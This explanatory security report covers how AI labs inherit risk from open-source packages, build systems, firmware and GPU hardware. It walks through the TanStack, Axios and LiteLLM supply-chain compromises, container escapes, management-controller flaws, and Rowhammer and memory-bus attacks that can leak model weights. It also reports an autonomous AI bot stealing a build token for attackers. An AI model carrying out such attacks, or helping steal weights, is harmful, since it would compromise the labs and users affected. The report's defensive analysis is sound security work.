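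Maintainers often fix a flaw in the development version but forget to copy the fix into the releases people use. Roi Nisimi of the security company Orca calls this a backport gap. In an interview with Josh Bressers, *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (2026), he says maintainers usually know they're fixing a vulnerability, and the note attached to the change often cites its advisory number. But they mostly have to copy fixes to older versions by hand, because only they know which versions they still support, and small teams neglect this work. Some projects have a label that should trigger the copying automatically but never apply it.

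A lab in this position can run the newest release and still be vulnerable. Attackers can find the flaw by reading the project's public history. Nisimi says his scans have found gaps "in the thousands", but the figure is rough and his employer sells security products. AI auditing should be good at catching these gaps, because an agent can compare the development version with the release and look for security fixes that appear in only one of them.

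**Maintainers call some flaws intended behaviour.** The best-known example in AI infrastructure is Ray. Anyone who could reach its control interface could run code on it without a password. When security researchers reported this in 2023, Anyscale, the company behind Ray, disputed that it was a vulnerability. Ray is meant to run people's code, and Anyscale expected customers to keep it inside a network that only trusted users could enter.

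The security firm Oligo reported in 2024 that attackers had been taking over Ray clusters reachable from the internet, in a campaign it named ShadowRay. The attackers mined cryptocurrency on the machines, which also held passwords and access tokens. An auditing agent would easily spot the missing password check, but reporting it to Anyscale again would have achieved little. The lab could close the route with its own network rules, provided it knew what Ray's designers had assumed.

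Loading a model file carries a similar risk. PyTorch has traditionally saved models using pickle, a Python format that can contain instructions as well as data, so opening a stranger's file can run the stranger's code. Python's documentation warns about this and treats it as a property of the format. In 2025, PyTorch changed its loading function to refuse most such instructions by default, which broke some existing programs. The newer safetensors format avoids the problem by storing only numbers and a description of how they are arranged, but old files and code remain in use.

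### What the lab can do without waiting

Open-source licences let a lab patch its own copy without a maintainer's permission, and with a capable model it can have a draft patch in minutes. This is often the right response to a serious flaw. Anthropic is especially well placed to do this because it knows about the flaws it finds months before the public does. Other labs running the same software have to find the flaw themselves or wait for the release.

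The main burden of a private patch is maintaining it. Stenberg writes that curl merged over 300 changes in a little more than three weeks of autumn 2026, about 200 of them bug fixes. A lab with a private version of curl has to bring in each new release, check that its own patch still fits and test the result, or it will miss other people's fixes. It also has to remember to drop its patch when an official one arrives. This work is a nuisance for one package, but doing it for several hundred requires a permanent team.

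IBM and Red Hat have tried to estimate the cost of everyone fixing the same flaw separately. In their model, a hypothetical flaw in JAXB, a Java tool for exchanging data, affects 285,000 applications and takes 5.7 million hours of engineering to repair, at a cost of $712.5 million. That comes to 20 hours and $2,500 per application. Red Hat's business is supporting open-source software, so it has an interest in a high estimate. Coding models should also reduce the cost.

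A private patch also isn't reviewed by the people who know the code best. For example, a lab that automatically applied the patch from the mistaken curl report would have introduced a vulnerability into a working program. Anthropic's terms for OSS Scanner warn that proposed patches can break code and limit the company's liability to $1,000.

Removing the package gets rid of both the flaw and the upkeep. This works for a small library that does one job, since the lab could ask a model to write a replacement with only the functions it needs, but a lab is unlikely to replace Linux this way. The replacement is the lab's own code, so AI code auditing can handle any flaws in it, from finding them to fixing them. But the lab also becomes its only maintainer. Somebody recently used AI agents to rewrite all of curl in Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors, and put the cost at $8,600. Stenberg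 points out that Rust would probably have prevented only 14 of the 81 vulnerabilities confirmed in curl in 2026, and that the rewrite was missing about 200 bug fixes by the time it was finished.

A lab can reject a package much more easily before anything depends on it. In May 2026, Anthropic committed to scanning any open-source package it adopts from then on. If a scan finds serious flaws and the maintainers don't respond, Anthropic can choose something else. Anthropic didn't mention later versions in the commitment, though they can introduce new flaws. A search for accidental flaws may also miss a package that somebody has deliberately poisoned. The commitment doesn't cover software Anthropic already uses, although the company says the more than 1,000 projects it had scanned by that May underpin much of its infrastructure.

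Isolating a program limits what an attacker can do with a flaw but doesn't remove the flaw. A lab can run a risky program in its own virtual machine, with no access to the internet or the weights. Someone has to write the rules for what the program can access and update them whenever its job changes, and the extra barriers can slow it down. Isolation suits a tool that converts uploaded images much better than a training framework, which needs fast connections between thousands of machines and direct access to the weights. The barriers are also software, much of it open source. The runc and Firecracker flaws on Anthropic's dashboard were in programs that labs and cloud companies use for isolation, so a lab that relies on them still has to install their patches quickly.

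## Poisoned packages and hijacked build systems

An attacker who can publish new versions of a dependency can add malicious code to the next release and wait for people to install it, without needing to find an accidental flaw. An audit of an earlier version does not protect against code added later.

Developers get most packages from public registries, mainly npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. One command downloads a package along with everything it depends on. Some packages run scripts during installation, so malicious code can start before anyone has looked at it. It usually searches the computer for credentials to steal. Removing the package afterwards doesn't undo the theft, so the victim has to replace every credential the code could have read.

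### Six minutes at TanStack

TanStack is a family of open-source JavaScript libraries for building web applications. Between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC on 11 May 2026, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages. The malicious code ran inside TanStack's build system, the automated service that tests code and publishes new releases. According to TanStack's *Postmortem*, the attacker published the versions without stealing a maintainer's npm password or access token.

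TanStack used GitHub Actions, which runs a project's automated jobs, called workflows, on temporary machines. One workflow measured how each proposed change would affect package size. GitHub normally waits for a maintainer's approval before running workflows on a newcomer's proposal, but this workflow used a setting that skips the approval. That morning, the attacker submitted a proposal that looked like a small cleanup. The workflow built the proposed code, which involved running it.

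The workflow's author had expected untrusted code and tried to limit the job to read-only permissions. Those permissions don't control the cache, a store of downloaded files that GitHub keeps so later jobs start faster. Jobs for outside proposals shared this cache with TanStack's release workflow. The malicious code saved altered files there under the name the release workflow would look for. Two minutes later, the attacker emptied the proposal and closed it, so a reviewer would have seen no changes, but the altered files stayed in the cache.

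Nearly eight hours later, a maintainer accepted an unrelated, legitimate fix, which started the release workflow. The workflow loaded the poisoned cache onto a machine allowed to publish. TanStack had followed good practice by using short-lived tokens, which GitHub issues to a workflow and npm accepts as proof of the workflow's identity. The malicious code copied the token from the machine's memory and used it to publish directly to npm. A second accepted fix triggered another run and another batch of packages.

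An audit of TanStack's library code would have missed this attack, because the malicious code never entered the main version of the source. Auditing the workflow files could have helped. TanStack admits that it hadn't checked its workflows for the dangerous setting, although the risk had long been known. Workflow files are usually public, so a lab could use a model to look for such settings in the projects it depends on, but the lab would have to persuade each project to change them.

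TanStack learned of the malicious releases from outsiders. Its summary gives the detection time as 20 minutes, but its timeline puts the first public report at about 19:50, half an hour after the first malicious release. The maintainers couldn't withdraw most of the packages themselves because npm doesn't allow this when other packages depend on them. They had to ask npm to do it, which left the malicious versions available for hours longer.

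The malware also spread by itself, using stolen credentials to publish infected versions of other packages the victim maintained. *TeamPCP's Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back* (Kurmi, 2026) attributes the campaign to a group called TeamPCP and lists official packages from the French AI company Mistral among those affected. The malware also added itself to coding tools, including Claude Code, to survive a restart. The security company SafeDep counted more than 170 affected npm packages and 404 malicious versions across npm and PyPI, according to Crawley Systems, a personal blog.

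### What a provenance record proves

A provenance record is a signed statement that identifies the repository, workflow and run that produced a package. It helps users spot a package that an attacker built on their own computer and uploaded with a stolen password, because the attacker normally can't obtain a valid record naming the real project's workflow.

The poisoned TanStack packages had valid provenance records, which were accurate because the packages did come from TanStack's release workflow. Kurmi reports that the packages met Build Level 3 of SLSA, a widely used standard for build security, and calls the worm behind them the first documented npm worm to produce such packages. As Kurmi explains, provenance confirms which build system produced a package but can't show that the system was working as intended. It also can't show that the source code is safe, since a deliberately malicious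 project can have equally valid records.

Anyone who followed the record to the run itself would have seen that the run had failed and skipped its normal publishing step, even though new packages had appeared on npm. It failed because the malicious code had broken TanStack's tests. TanStack suggests either checking whether each release came from the expected step or returning to a system in which a person reviews each release. Human review would slow releases down, and the reviewer would need to examine the finished package as well as the source.

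### Two incidents at OpenAI

OpenAI had encountered a poisoned version of Axios six weeks earlier. Axios is a JavaScript library for sending web requests, downloaded over 100 million times a week. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Impacted by North Korea-Linked Axios Supply Chain Hack* reports that attackers took over a lead maintainer's npm account in late March 2026 and published malicious versions. Security experts have attributed the attack to North Korean hackers.

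On 31 March, an automated workflow that OpenAI used to sign its Mac apps downloaded and ran one of these versions. A signing certificate lets a Mac confirm that an app comes from OpenAI, so someone who stole it could pass malware off as ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) concludes that the malware probably didn't steal the certificate, partly because of the order in which the workflow's steps ran. OpenAI replaced the certificate anyway.

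OpenAI traced the incident to two mistakes in the workflow's configuration. The workflow identified an outside component by a tag, a label that the component's owner can move to different code, instead of by the fingerprint of one exact version. It also had no minimum release age, a setting that makes a package manager refuse versions published too recently. OpenAI could read and change the configuration, so an AI code audit that covered workflow settings might have caught both mistakes, but it couldn't have protected the Axios maintainer's account.

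OpenAI planned to fully revoke the old Mac certificate on 8 May. The TanStack attack came three days later. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) says the malware affected two employees' devices. The attackers took what OpenAI calls "limited credential material" from some internal source code repositories that those employees could access. These repositories contained signing certificates for OpenAI's Windows, macOS, iOS and Android apps. The company replaced all the certificates, changed the other credentials in the repositories and temporarily restricted new code deployments.

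After the Axios incident, OpenAI had begun introducing a minimum release age for new packages and software to check their provenance. OpenAI says these protections would have prevented the download, but they had not yet reached the two devices. The minimum release age is probably what would have blocked it, because a basic provenance check would have accepted the TanStack packages.

OpenAI found no evidence that the attackers had accessed user data, compromised its production systems or intellectual property, or altered its software. However, it published this finding only two days after the attack, and investigations can take much longer. The security firm Mandiant began its investigation at Grafana Labs, another victim of the TanStack attack, on 1 June, three weeks after the break-in.

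### From a security scanner to a data supplier

LiteLLM is an open-source library that lets programs use models from many AI companies through one interface. It often has access to the keys for several of those companies' services, which makes it a valuable target. Attackers reached it in March 2026 through Trivy, a vulnerability scanner.

The security company Integrity360 traces the attack to late February, when an autonomous AI bot exploited a misconfigured workflow in Trivy's repository and stole a powerful access token. TeamPCP then used the access that remained to distribute a poisoned version of Trivy on 19 March. If this account is right, attackers were already using AI to find weaknesses in build systems.

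LiteLLM's build process ran Trivy without specifying a fixed version. Dholakia and Jaff (2026) explain in *Security Townhall Updates* that all the build steps shared one environment, which also contained permanent passwords for publishing releases. They believe the poisoned scanner stole these passwords. On 24 March, the attackers used them to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM. The code in LiteLLM's main repository remained clean, as TanStack's would in May.

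According to an alert from NHS Digital, part of England's health service, the malware ran whenever someone started any Python program in the environment where the package had been installed, even if they didn't run LiteLLM. Dholakia and Jaff say the packages were available for about 40 minutes, while NHS Digital gives 10:39 to 13:38 UTC, or about three hours. The longer period seems more likely because Integrity360 puts the discovery at 11:48, which is later than the 40-minute account would allow.

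One of the victims was Mercor, a company that supplies training data to AI labs. *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026) reports that Mercor confirmed its breach was tied to the LiteLLM attack. The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have stolen four terabytes of data and put it up for auction, according to BeyondMachines' *Mercor AI Startup Hit by Supply Chain Attack via LiteLLM Compromise*. The blog halfbuilt names OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as Mercor customers, though it gives the wrong date for the malicious LiteLLM releases.

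A lab that never used LiteLLM could still have had its material stolen from Mercor. Training data can reveal which skills a lab is trying to improve and how it teaches them, so a supplier may hold some of the research secrets that the lab protects internally. The lab can ask suppliers about their security and limit what it sends them, but it usually can't audit or repair their systems.

After March, LiteLLM started separating its build steps and planned to replace its permanent publishing passwords with short-lived tokens. TanStack was already using such tokens when attackers hijacked its releases in May. Short-lived tokens limit what a thief can do later, but they don't stop malicious code from publishing while the build is running. On 21 October, LiteLLM's release system built, signed and published another malicious version. LiteLLM says the attackers had to get past several independent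 security controls.

### Waiting or updating at once

A minimum release age works because researchers often discover poisoned packages quickly. Outsiders reported the TanStack attack within half an hour. The malicious Axios packages were available for three hours, according to CPO Magazine, and LiteLLM withdrew its October release the same day. Even a one-day wait would probably have protected users from all of these releases and the March versions of LiteLLM. Dholakia and Jaff also planned to add a waiting period for the packages that LiteLLM itself uses.

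Waiting to install a new release is dangerous when it fixes a flaw that attackers can already exploit. Suppose a lab waits seven days before installing any new release, and a new version of an image library it uses comes out with a note that it fixes a critical flaw. The note might be true, or an attacker might have taken over the maintainer's account and written it.

| The lab's decision | If 4.2.1 is a real fix | If 4.2.1 is poisoned |
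|---|---|---|
| Install it on 1 June | The lab closes the flaw that day | The malware steals the lab's credentials that day |
| Wait until 8 June | Attackers study the fix and can exploit the flaw from 2 June | The registry removes the package on 2 June, before the lab installs it |

Both rules are sensible, but the lab can't follow both on 1 June. Models can turn some patches into working attacks within hours, so a seven-day wait gives attackers most of a week to use those attacks.

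Exceptions for security fixes ease this conflict. The lab can keep the seven-day rule for ordinary releases but allow 4.2.1 through early if a security advisory names it as the fix for a known flaw. The advisory should come from outside the package, since an attacker can write anything in the release notes. Even then, the attacker may control the maintainer's other accounts, so a person or an AI agent should compare the new package with the old one before anyone installs it. If the comparison takes two hours, the lab can still close the flaw on 1 June.

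Some important fixes come without an advisory, so a lab that relies on advisories alone to grant the exception would delay them along with routine updates.

The lab can also update some machines sooner than others. A server that accepts files from the public needs a fix for the image library much sooner than a laptop that only opens the company's own pictures. For an urgent fix, engineers can copy the few changed lines from the public source into the lab's existing version. They still have to review those lines, but they avoid installing the new package. This would have avoided the malicious code in the TanStack attack and the March LiteLLM attack, because that code was in the published packages and not in the main source. However, the lab then has to maintain its own private patch.

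### Screening new releases with AI

The TanStack attack is the best evidence here that AI screening can catch a poisoned package. Kurmi, of the security company StepSecurity, credits its AI Package Analyst with detecting the attack. StepSecurity says one of the releases set off several of its detectors within minutes. The company sells this kind of protection, but TanStack also credits StepSecurity's researcher with the discovery.

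A reviewer could see that something was wrong with the packages without decoding the malware, which used three layers of scrambling and encryption. Kurmi compared two versions of one package and found that its compressed size had grown from 190 to 905 kilobytes. The new version had a new dependency that pointed to the attacker's code and a huge file that the package's own settings should have excluded.

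TanStack says it was lucky that the malware broke its tests. If the tests had passed, the normal publishing step would have run and produced cleaner-looking packages, and the attack might have stayed hidden for hours longer. An attacker could also add a few plausible lines to an existing function, leaving far fewer clues for an AI reviewer. The October version of LiteLLM contained compiled malware, which is harder to analyse than readable source code.

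There is less evidence that screening would have caught the March attacks in time. According to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks*, the first person to raise the alarm about LiteLLM was a researcher whose computer malfunctioned after he loaded the package. Integrity360's timeline places this more than an hour after the first malicious release and attributes the crash to a bug in the malware. Without that bug, the malware might have gone unnoticed for longer. Axios found and removed its own poisoned packages after three hours, according to CPO Magazine. AI screening might have spotted either attack sooner, but one success at TanStack can't show how often it would miss a poisoned package or block a harmless update.

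Whether a warning comes in time also depends on where the screening happens. A public alert after 30 minutes doesn't help someone who installed the package after five. A lab can avoid this problem by making all its computers download packages from an internal copy of the registry, which accepts a new version only after an AI agent has checked it. The check could then take an hour without exposing anyone. If the lab also waited a day before accepting each new version, other researchers would have time to report problems its own agent missed. This only works if every device and automated workflow has to use the internal copy. At OpenAI, two exceptions were enough to cause serious damage.

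The screening agent needs protection too, because it handles malicious packages. The lab should run it on an isolated machine without passwords or access tokens. LiteLLM's security scanner could access the project's publishing passwords, and that appears to be how the attackers got them.

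## Closed firmware, accelerator drivers and hardware

An internal package registry covers only the software that a lab chooses to install, but an AI server also runs a lot of software that comes with the hardware. Its GPUs (the processors that do most of the arithmetic for an AI model), network cards and motherboard all contain firmware, which is low-level software supplied by the maker. The maker usually keeps this code closed, so the lab can't read it, and the lab can't change it without the maker's help. The chips themselves can also fail or leak secrets, even when all the code is correct.

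### Who controls each layer

Most modern devices accept a firmware update only if it carries the maker's digital signature. Whoever can sign updates therefore decides when a device gets fixed. The table describes a typical server with NVIDIA GPUs.

| Layer | Who holds the source | Who can sign an update | What control of it gives an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU driver and its tools | NVIDIA, which publishes part of it | NVIDIA, though a lab can build the public parts itself | The whole server, including weights in GPU memory |
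| GPU firmware | NVIDIA | NVIDIA | The GPU, from beneath the driver |
| Network cards and switches | The maker, apart from some open-source switch software | Usually the maker | Traffic between servers, and sometimes direct access to memory |
| Management controller | A firmware company and the server maker | Usually the server maker | The whole machine, even with its operating system off |
| Processors and memory | The chip makers | The chip makers, for the small part that is updatable | The protections that all other software relies on |

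Network cards are more sensitive in an AI cluster than in an office because they often write data directly to GPU memory, bypassing the main processor. A compromised card could copy model weights as they load, and security software on the server might not detect it.

Labs differ in how much of this they control. Google designs its own AI chips, so it can read and sign code that its competitors can only get from a supplier. A lab that rents its servers leaves most of these updates to the cloud company.

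### Container escapes in NVIDIA's toolkit

The tools around the GPU driver are the layer most like ordinary software. A container is meant to be isolated from its host machine, so it can't normally use the GPU. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit connects the container to the GPU during startup, and it needs high privileges on the host to do so.

In July 2025, the cloud security company Wiz disclosed CVE-2025-23266, a flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit. According to Wiz's *NVIDIAScape*, a malicious container could break out and gain full control of the host. SC Media's *3-line exploit revealed for critical NVIDIA Container Toolkit flaw* reports that the attacker needed only a malicious library and a container with three lines of build instructions. On a server that several customers share, the flaw could expose their AI models to one another. In a lab's own cluster, a poisoned package in one container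 could use it to reach everything else on the machine.

CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, assessed the flaw on 18 July 2025. It rated the technical impact as total but knew of no attacks using the flaw, according to MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266*, the flaw's official record.

The toolkit had a similar problem a year earlier. CVE-2024-0132 was a race condition, in which an attacker can swap something after the program checks it but before the program uses it. This description comes from an AI-written post, also called *NVIDIAScape*, on a personal site. The post lists a third serious flaw in the toolkit and suggests that the repeated flaws point to a weakness in its design.

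AI code auditing can do a lot here because the toolkit's source is on GitHub. GitLab's advisory on the 2025 flaw links to it. A lab could have scanned this code before Wiz published and patched its own copy.

### A flaw in the management controller

A management controller is a small computer on a server's motherboard with its own processor and network connection. Technicians use it to restart the server, watch its screen or reinstall its operating system from another building. It works even when the server is switched off. An attacker who controls it can do the same things, and security software in the server's operating system is unlikely to detect the attack.

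Many server makers build their controllers on MegaRAC, firmware from the company AMI. In March 2025, the security company Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in MegaRAC, CVE-2024-54085. An attacker could get past the login with a simple web request, according to *Actively exploited vulnerability gives extraordinary control over server fleets*. Eclypsium's demonstration code created an administrator account without supplying a password. An attacker who took over one controller could use it to reach the others on the internal network.

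AMI had released a patch by 11 March, but owners couldn't install it until their server's maker had built it into its own firmware and released an update. The Hacker News (2025) reports that HPE and Lenovo had done this, and names the HPE Cray XD670, a server that holds eight NVIDIA H100 GPUs, among the affected models. Installing the update also meant taking the server out of service, which is expensive during a training run.

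On 25 June, CISA added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. It was the first management controller flaw on the list, according to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*. NIST's *CVE-2024-54085* gives 16 July as the deadline to apply the vendor's fix or, if there was none, stop using the product. Some companies were still waiting for complete patches when CISA issued its warning, more than three months after AMI's release, according to GIXtools' *AMI MegaRAC authentication bypass flaw is being exploitated, CISA warns*.

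In the meantime, a lab can protect itself by putting its management controllers on a separate network that only a few administrators' machines can reach. This keeps out attackers on the internet, but it doesn't help much once someone has taken over one of those machines. In the longer term, the lab can buy servers that use OpenBMC, an open-source alternative to products like MegaRAC. It can audit OpenBMC and, if the server maker agrees, sign its own fixed version.

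### Analysing firmware without the source

Capable models have made closed source much less of an obstacle. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic uses the model on compiled programs. Mythos Preview first reconstructs plausible source code from the machine instructions. Anthropic then gives it the reconstruction and the original program, and asks it to find vulnerabilities and check them against the original. Anthropic runs the model on the same program several times, as in an ordinary audit.

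Anthropic says this method found flaws in closed-source browsers and operating systems, including firmware flaws that gave its researchers full control of smartphones. None of these flaws had a patch when the article came out in April 2026, so readers couldn't check them. Anthropic published cryptographic fingerprints of two of the findings so it can later prove it already had them. The examples don't include server firmware, but a modern phone is probably a harder target than most management controllers.

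In a passage that Willison quotes, Anthropic lists "black box testing of binaries" among the tasks it expected its Project Glasswing partners to do. A lab could therefore download the firmware for its switches and servers from the manufacturers' websites and have a model examine it, unless the manufacturers encrypt the files.

This largely resolves the problem that a lab can't read the code, but it doesn't let the lab deploy a fix. A device that enforces signatures stores the maker's public key in its hardware and uses it to check each update. If the lab corrects even one byte, the signature no longer matches and the device rejects the file. A lab that had found the MegaRAC flaw by itself in January 2025 would still have had to report it to AMI, wait for AMI's patch, wait again for the server maker's version and then schedule the downtime.

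Attackers can exploit a flaw without the vendor's signature, so they can download the same firmware, run a similar model on it and use whatever they find the same day. Where vendors are slow to release fixes, better binary analysis could therefore help attackers more than defenders. But a lab that finds a flaw first can at least turn off the vulnerable feature or isolate the device, and send the vendor a precise report.

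Sometimes the signature check is faulty. In February 2025, Google found that AMD processors used an insecure method to check the signatures on microcode, the updatable instructions that control how a processor carries out commands. This flaw made it possible to load malicious microcode, according to a timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk. In principle, owners could use such a flaw to install their own fix, but leaving it unpatched for that purpose would also let attackers use it.

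The vendor is best placed to audit closed firmware because it has the source code and can sign the fix. NVIDIA is a Glasswing partner, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, so it can run Mythos Preview on its drivers and GPU firmware. Its customers would get any fixes when they installed the next release. A lab can encourage other suppliers to do the same by asking, before it signs a purchase contract, how they test their code and how quickly they ship fixes.

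### Memory errors that an attacker can cause

NVIDIA can't fix every flaw in its cards by auditing code. GPU memory stores each bit as an electric charge that leaks, so the memory has to refresh its contents dozens of times a second. The cells holding these charges are arranged in rows, and repeatedly opening one row to read it makes the neighbouring rows leak faster. If this happens often enough between refreshes, a bit changes from 0 to 1 or the reverse. In an attack called Rowhammer, the attacker's program reads its own memory very quickly, which can cause errors in memory it has no permission to write to.

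In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) were the first to flip bits in the memory of a separate graphics card by hammering, or repeatedly opening, nearby rows. They tested an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation card that cloud companies also rent out. Its memory has a defence that detects rows a program opens suspiciously often and refreshes their neighbours early. The defence could track only 16 rows in each bank (a section of memory), so they got past it by hammering 17 or more. A bit flipped after a program had opened a nearby row about 12,300 times.

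The researchers hammered four memory banks for about 30 hours each and got eight bit flips in total. They then tried four of the flips on five well-known image-recognition models. Two of the four reduced every model's accuracy to about 0.1% or less, including one model that had started at 80%. These two flips hit the most important bit of a weight's exponent, the part of a number that sets its scale, so one weight became enormous. The other two hit less important bits and had almost no effect.

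GPUHammer sabotages a model but doesn't steal it, and the conditions are demanding. The attacker has to share the GPU with the victim and get the victim's data placed in a vulnerable spot. The researchers had also turned off error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra check bits with the data and can repair a single wrong bit. Turning ECC on made AI programs 3% to 10% slower. The same attack caused no bit flips on an NVIDIA A100, a data-centre GPU, or on an RTX 3080.

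### From bit flips to stolen weights

GPUBreach, published in 2026 by a team that included all three GPUHammer researchers, turned bit flips into a way of stealing data. It flips bits in the GPU's page tables, which record where each program's memory is, so that an ordinary program can read and write all of the GPU's memory. The researchers say they used this to leak a language model's weights, according to Security Affairs' *GPUBreach exploit uses GPU memory bit-flips to achieve full system takeover*.

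GPUBreach then takes over the rest of the server by exploiting newly discovered bugs in NVIDIA's driver, according to BleepingComputer's *New GPUBreach attack enables system takeover via GPU rowhammer*. This works even when the server has enabled its IOMMU, a hardware unit that limits which parts of the server's memory a device can access.

The driver bugs in this attack are programming mistakes, so an AI audit could find them and NVIDIA could patch them. That would stop this way of taking over the server, but the bit flips would remain, and the attacker would still have access to GPU memory, where the weights are.

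Two other teams published similar attacks, GeForge and GDDRHammer, at about the same time. Heise's *GPUBreach* reports that GeForge can also take over the server, but only with the IOMMU off, and that GDDRHammer cannot. A GDDRHammer co-author quoted in Schneier's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* disagrees. He says that GDDRHammer gives access to all of the main processor's memory, which amounts to complete control. Google paid the GPUBreach researchers a $600 reward, compared with up to $43,000 for a serious flaw in Chrome. Heise takes this as a sign that Google doesn't see much danger.

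NVIDIA's main advice was to turn on ECC, which stopped the earlier attacks. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu et al., 2026) shows that this isn't enough for some cards. Earlier attacks spent much of their time hammering decoy rows to divert the memory's defence. GPUThor hammers the rows next to its target much more often than the decoys. On an A6000 with ECC off, this raised bit flips per gigabyte from 16 in GPUHammer to more than 114,000.

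With so many flips, some fall close enough together that ECC can't correct them. ECC can repair one wrong bit in a small block of data and detect two, but three can look like one. Lin and colleagues hammered four banks of the A6000 with ECC on. They caused 94 errors that ECC detected but couldn't repair, and one triple error that it miscorrected without warning.

A detected error crashes every program on the GPU, so an attacker could cause about one crash an hour. But the programs keep running for about 10 milliseconds before they crash, and 26 of the 94 errors could be used to take over the server in that time if its IOMMU was off. The triple error worked even with the IOMMU on. In both cases the attacker needed about four days to find suitable bits, and the memory attack then took less than two minutes.

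These attacks worked on four cards from one generation, the A4000 to the A6000, and only one of those cards had ECC on during the tests. GPUThor caused no bit flips on several newer cards or on the A30, which uses high-bandwidth memory (HBM), as do most GPUs that frontier developers use for training. Researchers with special test equipment have flipped bits in an older version of HBM, so it isn't immune, but the danger to a lab's main training cluster is unproven. The attacks are a more immediate concern for workstations and cheaper servers with vulnerable cards, especially where untrusted code runs on the same GPU as a valuable model.

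No patch can stop memory cells from leaking. Lin and colleagues recommend better defences inside future memory chips and stronger error correction, which would use more memory and might slow the card down. In the meantime, administrators can watch for a sudden rise in corrected errors, although the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors.

### Listening to the wires between chips

Confidential computing is meant to protect data from whoever runs the machine. The processor encrypts a program's memory while the program runs, and the protection can extend to a GPU. Before receiving secrets, the machine provides an attestation, a signed statement of its hardware and software. A lab could use this to run its model in someone else's data centre, releasing the decryption key for the weights only after a valid attestation.

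In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published *TEE.fail*, an attack on this kind of protection. They put a device called an interposer between a server's processor and its DDR5 memory, the current standard for servers, and recorded the traffic. Hobbyists could build the equipment for less than $1,000 from second-hand parts.

The researchers extracted information from the encrypted traffic without breaking the encryption. Identical data written to the same place in memory produces identical encrypted data, so an observer can recognize repeats. If the data has few possible values, the observer can gradually build a dictionary that maps encrypted values to the originals (Intel, 2025). The researchers used the traffic to recover attestation keys from machines that Intel's own checks rated as fully up to date.

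With the stolen keys, an attacker can make a machine look protected when it isn't. SecurityWeek reports that this also undermines NVIDIA's confidential computing, because the attacker can run AI workloads with no protection. In the example of the lab using someone else's data centre, a dishonest operator could present a valid attestation, receive the key and copy the weights.

AMD and Intel don't plan to fix this. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that AMD won't provide mitigations because its technology isn't designed to prevent physical attacks. Intel takes the same position on its affected Xeon processors, as it did on WireTap and Battering RAM, two earlier attacks on servers with older memory. This leaves the owner of the building responsible for keeping interposers out.

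TEE.fail needs someone to open the server, so an attacker can't use it over the internet or on thousands of machines at once. Some attacks of this type don't need special equipment on the wires. Unmitigated Risk lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights by watching patterns in encrypted memory. Such side channels can exist even when the program and the encryption work as designed. Programmers can sometimes rewrite sensitive code so that its memory patterns reveal less, but the chip still produces the leak.

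### Hardware that someone altered before delivery

An attacker can also compromise a server before the lab receives it. An NSA document leaked by Edward Snowden describes agency staff intercepting network equipment on its way to customers, installing implants and sending it on. An attacker with access to a factory could install similar implants in every unit in a batch.

If the implant is in the firmware, the lab may be able to find it by comparing the device's firmware with the maker's official copy. An extra chip or a change to an existing chip's design leaves the official code untouched, so an audit of that code would find nothing. Labs can photograph or X-ray a few boards and compare them with a trusted sample, but this won't reliably reveal a change inside a chip. Labs can also make it harder for an attacker to target the right server by buying through several channels and not telling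 suppliers which machines will hold the weights.

### Measured boot, attestation and physical control

A lab that can't audit its firmware can at least check that nobody has replaced it. In measured boot, each program that runs during startup takes a cryptographic fingerprint of the next one before starting it. A security chip records the fingerprints in a form that later software can't erase without restarting the machine. The chip signs the record and sends it to another of the lab's servers, which compares it with a list of approved versions. The lab can withhold the key to the weights from any machine whose record doesn't match.

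Checking measured boot results against a list of approved firmware works well against an attacker who has installed altered firmware on a server. It can't show that the approved firmware is safe, just as the valid provenance records on TanStack's poisoned packages couldn't show that they were harmless. A server with the vulnerable version of MegaRAC would have matched the list until MegaRAC's maker released a fix and the lab removed the old version from the list. Measured boot also describes the machine only at startup, so it misses Rowhammer, which changes data in memory later. It may not cover the firmware in every network card or disk either.

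TEE.fail goes further by stealing the keys that make an attestation believable. A lab that relies on attestation should therefore know where each machine is and who can touch it. For example, it could accept attestations only from servers it has registered at its own sites, and so reject a forged one from elsewhere. This works only if the lab identifies each machine by something other than the keys that an interposer can steal.

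Physical control means guards, locked rooms and cages, cameras, and seals that show whether someone has opened a case. These measures don't protect against flaws that an attacker can reach over the network, such as the one in MegaRAC, and they are harder to enforce in a building that the lab shares with other companies. Even in the lab's own building, technicians have to open servers to repair them. Someone replacing a faulty memory module has the kind of access that TEE.fail requires, so a lab may want two people present at every repair of the machines that hold the weights.

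## Risk inherited from cloud and identity providers

Most frontier developers rent at least some of their servers from another company, which employs the guards and technicians at the data center. That company also supplies the software that starts the machines, stores the encryption keys and controls who can issue commands. A different supplier may run the lab's login page. The lab can't audit most of this code, and a break-in at either supplier can expose the lab even if its own code has no flaws.

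OpenAI relied on Microsoft's cloud for years, and by the end of 2025 it had also signed contracts with Oracle, CoreWeave, Google and Amazon. Anthropic uses Amazon and Google, and in November 2025 it agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. Google DeepMind uses its parent company's data centres. If a lab keeps its weights with three providers, a thief needs to succeed at only one of them.

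### Who runs what

Cloud companies call the division of security work "shared responsibility". The provider secures the cloud itself, and the customer secures whatever it puts there, including its own settings.

The provider's hypervisor divides one physical server into isolated virtual machines. Its control plane carries out customers' commands, such as "start a thousand servers" or "let this account read that folder". Its key storage holds the keys that encrypt customers' files and uses those keys on request. The table shows a typical arrangement of these layers, with the lab's own layers at the top.

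| Layer | Who runs it | Can the lab read the code? | Can the lab test it? | Can the lab change it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs, data and permissions | The lab | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Operating system and containers | The lab | Mostly, as open source | Yes | Yes |
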